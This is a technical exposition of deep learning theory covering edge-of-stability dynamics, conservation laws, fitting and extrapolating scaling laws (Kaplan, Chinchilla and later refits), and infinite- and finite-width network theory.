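Theorists explained the plateau after experiments had established it. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) starts from the fact that a network's curvature, unlike that of a quadratic, changes as the weights move. In a valley whose walls get steeper in one direction, let z be the position along the valley and x the distance from its floor. The walls then contribute ½S(z)x² to the loss, where S(z) is the curvature at z. The slope across the valley is S(z)x, which changes sign each time the weights jump to the other side. The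 slope along the valley is ½S′(z)x², which has the same sign on both sides because x is squared. The walls' pushes across the valley therefore largely cancel out, while their pushes along it add up, always towards the flatter part.

Damian and colleagues find the same push in smooth loss functions generally by expanding the loss to third order, one order beyond the usual analysis. In simplified form, with x as the displacement along the sharpest direction and y as the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, they get

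new x ≈ −(1 + ηy) x

new y ≈ y + η(α − βx²/2).

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β how strongly the swings lower it. Suppose η is 0.01 and the sharpness has reached 210, so that y is 10. Each swing is then 10 percent larger than the one before, and if y stayed at 10 the swings would be more than 100 times larger after 50 steps. But once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness begins to fall. When it drops below 200, the swings shrink, ordinary training raises the sharpness again, and the cycle restarts. (The equations are closely related to those for populations of predators and prey.)

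Damian and colleagues prove that a fuller version of the equations predicts the loss and the sharpness up to small errors for a limited number of steps. Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening is taking place, which they do not explain, and that only one direction is at the threshold. The predictions closely matched real training runs on two three-layer image networks and a two-layer transformer. Some further experiments, especially with a surprise-based loss, violated one of the assumptions and needed a more general version of the equations. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided such difficulties by constructing a simple function that behaves in the same way. They explained rigorously why training on this function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

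In practice, several directions often reach the threshold together, and the swings then interact in ways that can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to predict each swing and averaged over time instead. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is not. If we call it σ², the averaged weights w follow

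dw/dt = −η (∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness. The extra term acts as a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², they use the observation that sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value keeps it there, σ² = 2α/β, which is also the balance point in Damian and colleagues' equations. When several directions are at the threshold, a matrix takes the place of σ². This "central flow" is thus partly derived and partly empirical: the penalty comes from the training rule, while the plateau comes from experiments.

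Cohen and colleagues ran the central flow alongside real full-batch training in six architectures, on images and on a sorting task. The flow's weights generally stayed close to those of the real run, and much closer than under gradient flow, which is idealised training with infinitely small steps. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the swings, although individual swings look erratic.

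But this match is an experimental finding, and nobody has proved a limit on the error. The match was worse at higher learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinear steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and often worse with cross-entropy loss. The calculation takes so much computation that it could be tested only on small networks, so it can help explain a training run but can't forecast one with little computation.

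The loss also provably never rises along the central flow. In a sense, this restores the guarantee that the descent lemma no longer provides, but only for the averaged path. Extending it to the real weights would require a bound on their distance from that path.

For full-batch training, the edge of stability gives a good point prediction of sharpness. At a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum, the sharpness will probably level off near 200, and repeated runs could put an interval around that number. Even then, the prediction would be of little use for judging how good the network will be, and the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues explicitly makes no claim that sharpness is connected with performance on new data.

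### Regularities in representations and weights

Other laws describe the network that training produces. One of these, neural collapse, concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into a fixed number of classes C. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that late in training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class cluster tightly around their average. The C averages form the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, the lines from the centre to any two corners meet at an angle of about 96 degrees.

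Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the training objective when the loss is cross-entropy and training includes weight decay, a slight pull of all weights towards zero. Simon and colleagues add that the classes typically become more separated with each layer, often in a regular way. Researchers have found a similar pattern in large language models, where each layer reduces a measure of next-token error by roughly the same factor. Neural collapse lets a developer predict how the training examples are arranged inside the network, but an unfamiliar input may land anywhere, including right next to the wrong class.

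The neural feature ansatz is about the other end of the network. (An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer.) Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training, the first layer's weight matrix W₁ approximately satisfies

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs x of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x) shows how the network's output f would change with a small change in each input number. The left side measures how strongly the first layer picks up each input number and each pair of them. The right side measures how much the output depends on them. If a network's answers depend on the centre of a picture and never on the corners, the first layer should give the corners very little weight.

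Simon and colleagues call the rule "heuristic and inexact", although it is often very accurate for the leading eigenvectors, the combinations of inputs that the first layer responds to most. Similar rules hold in deeper layers, and theorists have only partial explanations so far. The rule can therefore be used to estimate which inputs matter most on average, but with no stated limit on the error.

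The conservation laws are exact, at least under gradient flow. Researchers first noticed them in networks without nonlinear steps. The simplest such network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output depends only on the product ab, so one could double a and halve b without changing anything. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to ab. A training step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, and a little algebra gives

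new a² − new b² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

As the learning rate goes to zero, the loss per step shrinks with η² while the number of steps grows only with 1/η, so under gradient flow a² − b² stays constant throughout training. With ordinary steps it slowly leaks away. If ηg is 0.01, each step removes 0.01 percent of it. For larger linear networks, the conserved quantity is the matrix

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

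and likewise for every later pair of neighbouring layers. In a two-layer linear network with one output, this is even enough to derive the neural feature ansatz. If the weights start near zero, the difference stays near zero, which forces the two layers to line up and makes the two sides of that formula proportional.

Later work traced these laws to symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. Emmy Noether had shown that symmetries in physics give rise to conserved quantities, and a similar argument works here. It also covers parts of modern networks:

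- When a unit replaces negative numbers with zero, one can multiply its incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The sum of squares of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights is conserved.
- A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the overall size of the weights just before it has no effect. Under gradient flow their total length stays constant. With ordinary steps it grows, because the gradient is at right angles to the weights and each step adds η² times the gradient's squared length to theirs.
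- The last stage of a classifier or language model turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The sum of the constants that the last layer adds to the scores is conserved, and plain gradient steps preserve even this exactly.

Simon and colleagues also list a rotation symmetry in attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. Under gradient flow, the corresponding quantity provably stays constant for every dataset and every loss function. Training on batches doesn't break these conservation laws by itself, since each batch's loss has the same symmetries. They are broken by finite step sizes, weight decay, and optimisers that give each weight its own step size. For ordinary training, one can often calculate how much the quantity drifts.

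### From geometry to behaviour

The conservation laws hold whatever the network is learning, which makes them reliable but also means they do not reveal what it has learned. The central flow has a similar limitation. Cohen and colleagues point out that their analysis treats the loss as a black box, so it shows that a high learning rate penalises sharpness but not how that penalty affects what the network learns. The neural feature ansatz is the most closely related to the network's behaviour, because it reflects which inputs affect the output. But it is an average over the data, so a rare phrase that triggers dangerous advice may barely affect it.

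Suppose a developer trains two classifiers to mark requests as harmless or dangerous, but swaps the labels in the second one's training data. If the developer also swaps the second network's two output units at the start, the two training runs are identical apart from the swap. The networks have the same sharpness and loss at every step, the same last-layer geometry, the same conserved quantities, and the same sensitivity to each part of the input, even though the first blocks dangerous requests and the second lets them through and blocks harmless ones.

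## Fitting a scaling law and judging its extrapolation

Test loss measures the probabilities that a model gives to real text, so it describes the model's behavior more directly than sharpness or any conserved quantity does. Developers also rely on laws for test loss more than on laws for any other quantity. They can usually afford only one full-size training run, so they train a family of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and use the curve to choose the large model's size and the amount of training text.

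### Two straight lines that disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable constants) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data were plentiful, the loss closely followed

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Doubling N multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A similar law with an exponent of 0.095 held for the amount of data. The network's proportions hardly mattered, and a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth had only a slight effect. Taken literally, the formula lets the loss fall towards zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually,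 but they saw no sign of it in their range.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget C, a bigger model means less data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By their calculation, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, several developers trained very large models on roughly 300 billion tokens each, including OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion.

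In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, and correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. This strongly supports the new allocation at one budget, though Hoffmann and colleagues note that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

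Both teams had points close to a straight line, but their results disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all its models, and the losses it read off partway through were higher than those of a run planned to end there. Porian and colleagues (2024) later traced the gap mainly to other causes: how Kaplan's team counted the compute of the last layer, how long it took to warm up the learning rate, and settings that suited some model sizes better than others. All of these affected small models differently from large ones. An error that varies with model size tilts the fitted line instead of just shifting it, and the tilted line can look as straight as the correct one.

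### The formula and how to fit it

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor and two power laws:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It should equal the entropy of the text, the part that no model could predict. A / N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, where A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. B / D^β is likewise the loss added by training on only D tokens. The five constants E, A, α, B and β all come from measurements.

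Fitting a scaling law starts with designing a family of small models. They need to vary in both size and data, because if every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the fit can't separate the penalty for limited size from the penalty for limited data. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) advise weighing the number of models, their sizes and the tokens each receives against one another, since all three use compute and affect the accuracy of the forecast.

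Everything else should follow a fixed recipe. The recipe has to include rules for changing settings with scale, since a learning rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one model from an open project that publishes its training runs, gives an example. Its rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. At 7 billion tokens, the factor is 0.73.

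After training, the developer measures each model's average loss on unseen text and looks for the constants that match these losses best. "Best" depends on how heavily large misses count. Let z be the natural logarithm of the predicted loss minus that of the measured loss, so that a z of 0.01 is a miss of about 1 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber penalty:

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ,

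with δ = 0.001. Under a purely squared penalty, a run that the formula misses by 1 percent would count 100 times as much as one it misses by 0.1 percent. Under this one it counts 19 times as much, so a few odd runs can't drag the whole curve towards them. With a larger δ, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted the larger ones badly.

The total penalty has several local minima, and a search that starts in the wrong place may settle in a poor one. Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search from each of 4,500 points on a grid of starting values and kept the best result.

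Researchers usually estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. If they have 240 runs, for example, they draw 240 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fit the formula again. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the fitted constants shows how much they depend on which runs were in the sample. The spread does not measure errors that all the runs share, or show whether the formula still holds at a larger size.

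To estimate the extrapolation error, the developer leaves the largest runs out of the fit and predicts their results. These runs must not influence any choice about the fit. If someone picks δ, or the formula itself, because it predicts the largest runs well, those runs no longer give a fair estimate of the error. The developer should refit to all the data only after this test, then extrapolate to the target and write the forecast down before training starts.

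### Two sets of coefficients from one experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their raw data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of it from a graph in the paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five odd runs with very little data for their size, fitted the same formula to the other 240 and got clearly different constants:

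| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The published uncertainty was also implausibly small. Minimising the formula for a fixed amount of compute C shows that the best model size grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80 percent interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, while Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times wider. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

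One of its lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the search stopped too early. The bootstrap fits also stopped early, so they hardly moved from their starting points and all agreed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and got an interval about 0.045 wide. A falsely narrow interval also reappeared when each bootstrap fit started from the finished solution, a common shortcut. Judging a scaling law therefore includes checking how the bootstrap fits started and whether they finished.

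The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give

1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921,

and Besiroglu and colleagues' give

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974.

The two totals differ by less than 3 percent, although the data penalty is almost twice as large in the first as in the second. Now take a model with 100 times as many parameters and 100 times as many tokens, which needs 10,000 times the compute:

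1.693 + 0.018 + 0.038 = 1.750,

1.817 + 0.016 + 0.014 = 1.848.

(The terms are rounded, so they don't always add up exactly.) The gap has grown from 0.053 to 0.098, and at still larger sizes it would approach 0.124, the difference between the floors. By then the floor makes up 97 or 98 percent of the predicted loss, but no run has come near the floor, so the fit has to estimate it from how the curve bends at much smaller sizes.

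Suppose a developer wants a loss of 1.80. Under the first set of constants, about 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and 12 times its tokens would be enough, but under the second, no amount of compute would be, because 1.80 is below its floor. Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no floor, predicts a loss of 1.21 for a model with 7 trillion parameters and unlimited data. They used different text and tokens, so the losses are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from the missing floor.

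Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on their floor. Even that may be too small, since restoring the five excluded runs raises the floor to 1.89 and the forecast for the hundredfold model to about 1.91. Those runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so one can reasonably argue that the formula was never meant to cover them. But someone must then decide where the formula's range begins, and that choice moves the forecast by more than two standard errors.

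Rounding also causes errors. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, and the more precise 0.2849 appeared only in the paper's source file. At 1.4 trillion tokens, using the rounded value makes the data penalty 15 percent larger.

The main practical conclusion holds under both sets of constants, which correctly predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, by 0.046 and 0.026. The corrected fit also puts the optimal ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, whereas their own constants implied about 70. But for budgets of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a tenfold range, even though it ranks the two models correctly.

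### Equally good fits

Even with the software corrected, uncertainty remains because quite different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tried to find all such constants. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. Their program then searches boxes of possible constants, where each box sets a lowest and a highest value for every constant. For a given run, the lowest values together give the smallest loss that any fit in the box can predict, and the highest values give the largest. If the measured loss lies outside this range, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Adding the penalties for these unavoidable misses across runs gives a lower bound on the penalty of any fit in the box. The program discards the box if this bound is worse than the penalty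 of the best fit so far, and otherwise splits the box in two and tests each half.

This gives a provable limit on how much better any undiscovered fit could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four published sets of runs, using a grid of starting points close to the usual one. The standard search had returned fits with penalties between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. They then looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit and extrapolated their curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146.

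Better optimisation narrows the range but does not necessarily eliminate it. On artificial data, two fits still differed 75-fold even though both had penalties provably within 1 percent of the best possible.

These factors matter less if one only wants to predict the loss. The curve is nearly flat close to the floor, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, lowering the hundredfold model's loss from 1.848 to 1.838 would take about nine times the compute. A forecast of the loss can be accurate to within 1 percent even when a forecast of the compute needed to reach a target loss is nearly useless. Developers should say which of the two they are promising.

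Mlodozeniec and Frei's ranges also assume that the formula is right and take each measured loss at face value, although another random start would have given a slightly different one. A different formula can change the forecast too. *Skaling*, by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), compares Hoffmann's formula with

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ,

in which the two penalties interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' work. On one full grid of runs, both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variation and made similar errors on the most distant predictions. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the older formula's error on those predictions was six times as large as the new one's. A close match to the runs in the fit, then, is weak evidence about distant ones, especially if few runs are large in both size and data.

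### Forecasts made before the run

Despite these reasons for doubt, some developers have accurately predicted a model's loss. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The team fitted a power law in compute plus a floor to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. This extrapolation in compute is about as large as the step from Chinchilla to the hundredfold model above.

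This is impressive, but it was one forecast by a company that chose what to publish, and we don't know how many similar ones failed. A forecast that outsiders can read before the result is better evidence. In spring 2026 the Marin project published a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which it uses 16 billion for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model had a lower loss. The forecast therefore held as an upper limit but was somewhat too high as a point prediction. To forecast an interval, the team would have had to state how far below 2.252 the loss could fall.

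Marin titled its report on Delphi, the family of models with the learning-rate rule described earlier, *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. The Delphi runs are also among the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found such a wide spread at 300 times the compute. The two results are compatible, because the success of one curve does not show that the data had ruled out the others. A team can pick one of many curves that fit equally well and turn out to be right, perhaps because its recipe keeps large and small models comparable, or because the curves differ much less in loss than in compute.

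### Why power laws arise

We could more easily justify trusting a distant extrapolation if we knew why the loss follows a power law and what determines the exponent. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which start from the structure of the data.

The first is geometric. Suppose that natural data lie near a surface with d dimensions, and that a model with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches, each roughly N^(−1/d) across. If the model fits a straight-line approximation in each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width, so its squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. The loss above the floor then falls as N^(−4/d). An α of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions. But predicting the exponent would require measuring the dimension of text separately, and it isn't obvious how to define that dimension.

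Another explanation is based on how networks store features, such as "this word is a verb" or "this text is about law". A network whose layers are m numbers wide can represent far more than m features by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference between features shrinks as 1/m. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to the number of layers times m². If the number of layers grows in proportion to m, N grows as m³ and the loss from interference falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent 1/3 is close to the fitted α, but it depends on the assumption that layers and width grow together.

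Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn separate skills in order of how often each is needed in the data. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−1−s). A model with room for n skills learns the n most common ones, and the loss from the rest is proportional to n^(−s). If n is proportional to N, then α equals s. If data are the limit instead, and a skill has to appear some minimum number of times to be learned, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(1+s)) skills, so β should equal s/(1 + s).

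This simple version therefore predicts one exponent from the other. It predicts a β of 0.25 from Hoffmann and colleagues' α, close to their fitted value of 0.285. It predicts 0.26 from Besiroglu and colleagues' α, but their fitted value is 0.366, more than five standard errors higher. So an error in a fitting program can also make a theory look better than it is.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, borrow a method that physicists use to explain power laws near phase transitions. It repeatedly removes the finest details of a system and rescales what is left. If the description looks the same after each round, its quantities follow power laws. Their starting point is an extremely wide network, for which the training result has a simple form. Any target can be split into patterns k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and with P examples the network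 learns the fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of each, where λ_k measures how easily the network learns the pattern and κ the noise in training. If λ_k falls as k^(−1−p), the network learns roughly the first P^(1/(1+p)) patterns. If the squared size of each pattern in the target falls as k^(−1−q), the remaining error falls approximately as P^(−q/(1+p)). With p = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, 100 times as many examples let the network learn 10 times as many patterns, and the error drops to 32 percent of its old value.

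Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a weak extra term, representing finite width or a different loss, and check whether it grows or fades under the rescaling. In the cases they study, it fades with enough data, so different networks end up following the same law. They also suggest that a small system and a large one are comparable when the rescaling turns one into the other. This would give networks a partial counterpart to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to compare flows in pipes of different sizes. But they study only weakly nonlinear networks and assume that the data follow power laws. They also note that "scale" has no standard definition for data or models.

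All these accounts produce a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so we cannot tell from the line which of them is right. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports that the exponents can change with how the data are prepared and with whether the network adapts its internal features during training. It also mentions that the form of the law may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives. Simon and colleagues see some recent progress towards calculating the exponents in advance, but for now both the constants and the evidence of how far they hold have to come from measurements.

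### What the fit earns

Researchers also have to refit a scaling law whenever the data or the recipe changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared benchmark scores because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer models cut it 3.7-fold. A law fitted to the 2019 combination would therefore be badly wrong about the 2025 one. Even a single company's trend can change, as OpenAI's did when its loss began to fall much faster in 2026.

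A developer who keeps to one architecture, one data source and one training recipe can justify an interval for a model's average loss. For example, the developer might claim that a model of this design with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from this source by this recipe, will have an average loss between 1.95 and 2.00 on unseen text from the same source. Within the range of sizes already tested, a bootstrap interval widened to account for variation between repeated runs supports such a claim fairly well. Outside that range, the bootstrap captures only part of the possible error, so the interval's width should be based mainly on the errors of past extrapolations.

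A developer who bases a forecast's interval on the largest error among earlier forecasts needs 19 of them to call it a 95 percent interval. If n earlier forecasts and the new one are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), which is 5 percent when n is 19. The earlier forecasts should extrapolate about as far as the new one, and several forecasts from the same small runs don't count as separate trials. Few developers can have 19 such forecasts for full-size models. They can reach that number by adding forecasts for smaller models, but it is uncertain whether a jump from small to medium is exchangeable with one from large to enormous. For long extrapolations, developers can therefore honestly claim only an interval that depends on the law continuing to hold, without a firm probability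 attached.

Even a perfect forecast of the average loss would miss rare events. Suppose a particular ten-token phrase appears once in every 100 million tokens, and training lowers the loss on each of its tokens from 10 to almost 0. The average loss falls by about 10 × 10 / 100,000,000, or one millionth. A forecast interval 0.05 wide is 50,000 times wider than that drop, so it cannot show that the model has learned the phrase, even if the phrase is an instruction for making a poison.

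## Deriving an effective theory and its range of validity

When theorists derive a theory from a network's own equations, they can find where it will fail by calculating the terms they dropped. They can't do this with a fitted scaling law. A small quantity controls the size of the dropped terms. For the gravitational energy mgh, it was h/R, the height divided by the Earth's radius. For neural networks, it is usually 1/n, where n is the number of units in each layer, called the width.

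### Infinitely wide networks

Before training, a network's weights are random. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. If the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the sum would grow as √n, so developers give them a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If many infinitely wide networks start with different random weights and receive the same input, their outputs then follow an exactly Gaussian distribution. Theorists can describe these outputs completely using only their variances and the covariances between outputs for different inputs, which they can calculate one layer at a time.

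What training does to such a network depends on how fast the last layer's weights shrink as the width grows. Suppose they also shrink as 1/√n. Each weight then hardly moves during training, although the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Because the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation is enough:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

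Here ∇f lists how much the output would change with a small change in each weight. Training now depends on the weights only through

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. With a squared loss, if the output on x′ is too high by e, a step changes the output on x by −ηeK(x, x′). With η = 0.1, e = 0.5 and K = 2, the output on x falls by 0.1. If training continues with small steps until the network fits all its examples x₁, x₂ and so on, the result is

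f(x) = f(x; θ₀) + c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + …,

where the numbers c are those that make every training answer correct. This is kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples.

Theorists can therefore solve the whole training process and often predict the average error on new data accurately from K and the structure of the data. But the hidden layers respond to every input just as they did before training, so the network learns no new features. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues note that its formulas often greatly overestimate how much data a real network needs, although there is evidence that the fine-tuning of language models comes close to this regime.

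In the other regime, which theorists call rich, the last layer's weights shrink as 1/n. The output of an infinitely wide network then starts at zero, and the weights must move further to produce an answer. Hidden features change throughout training, and groups of units specialise in different patterns in the data. This limit is harder to solve but closer to what useful networks do.

The same choice exists at ordinary widths, where one can multiply the output by a constant α. Take a function αh with a single weight, and let h′ and h″ be the slope and curvature of h. To change the output by 1, the weight has to move by about 1/(αh′). The straight-line approximation then leaves out a term of size

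½ αh″ × (1/(αh′))² = h″ / (2αh′²).

If the slope and the curvature are both 1, this term is 0.017 for α = 30, which is negligible next to the change of 1. For α = 0.1 it is 5, so the approximation fails. Simon and colleagues show the difference in a network with 200 hidden units that learns to imitate one with three. The weights barely moved at α = 30 while the loss fell, but at α = 0.1 they grew and turned towards the directions of the smaller network's three units.

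### Depth divided by width

Real networks have finite width, so theorists need to know how far they are from the limit. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, start from the infinitely wide network with ordinary 1/√n scaling and add corrections. They write the probability distribution of the trained network's output as

p = p₀ + p₁/n + p₂/n² + …,

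where p₀ is the Gaussian result, and keep the first two terms. One might expect the width alone to decide whether this is accurate. But the corrections build up from layer to layer, so their size depends on r = L/n, where L is the depth, or number of layers.

A network without nonlinear steps shows why. Let each layer have n units and each weight have variance C/n, and let q be the average squared activation in a layer. Given one layer's activations, each unit in the next is Gaussian with variance Cq, so q is multiplied on average by C at each layer. After 50 layers, q has grown on average by a factor of 117 if C = 1.1, and shrunk to half a percent of its starting value if C = 0.9. It stays constant on average only if C = 1, a condition that Roberts and Yaida call criticality.

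Even at C = 1, the next layer's q is an average over only n squared Gaussian numbers. It therefore equals the old q times a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the variance of q across different random starts, divided by its squared mean, is

(1 + 2/n)^L − 1 ≈ 2L/n = 2r.

The first correction gives the 2r on the right. For this simple network we can compare it with the exact value on the left. At a width of 1,000:

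| Layers | r = L/n | First correction | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 6.37 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 6 | 400 |

The approximation is 1 percent too low at ten layers, 10 percent too low at 100, and useless at 3,000. We can find these errors without training or running a network. The average is also misleading in very deep networks. At 3,000 layers, the mean of q over random starts still equals its starting value, but q has fallen below about 5 percent of that value in half of all networks and become enormous in a few.

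Roberts and Yaida find that the leading departure from a Gaussian is 2r without nonlinear steps, 5r for ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and two thirds of r for tanh units, which apply an S-shaped function. At a width of 1,000, this departure does not exceed 0.1 in ReLU networks with up to 20 layers or tanh networks with up to 150.

The ratio r also controls how much the network learns. At r = 0 the hidden features are frozen, and the first correction lets them change. A network should therefore be deep enough to learn features but not so deep that its signals become erratic. Roberts and Yaida estimate the best compromise by finding the r at which the two halves of the last layer are most informative about each other before training. For a ReLU network with ten outputs, this r is 0.016, or 16 layers at a width of 1,000. The estimate assumes that this shared information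 indicates a useful network, which is much less secure than the expansion itself.

The expansion also supports only limited guarantees. The size of the first omitted term suggests how large the error is but does not bound it, and the results describe the distribution over random initializations rather than any one network. Roberts and Yaida say they checked their formulas in experiments, but they chose not to print the comparisons.

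### Residual networks and transformers

The calculations mostly concern the simplest kind of deep network, a plain stack of layers, as Facebook AI (2021) acknowledged when it announced the book. Large models today are residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the random matrix. Roberts and Yaida multiply the bypassing part by a constant γ. With γ² = 0.9, and weights adjusted to preserve the signal, the ReLU coefficient falls from 5 to 0.41. A network can then be about twelve times as deep with the same correction, and the theory's accuracy no longer depends on r alone. At γ = 1, the usual choice in practice, no random starting weights satisfy the criticality condition, and the calculation does not carry over directly.

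One can also take residual networks to infinite depth in more than one way. With L layers, the activations change smoothly from layer to layer if each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/L, but wander randomly if it shrinks as 1/√L. Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained in these two ways reach qualitatively different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit matters more. Attention adds other sizes that can grow independently, such as the number of heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and the length of the text.

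With a fixed dataset, an infinitely wide network can fit every example exactly, so this limit cannot reproduce the scaling laws for model size. Developers train larger models on more data, and a theory of those laws probably has to let model size and dataset size grow together. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, r is about 0.008. This small value does not by itself show that the theory applies to GPT-3, because the calculation that identified r as the relevant quantity was for plain stacks.

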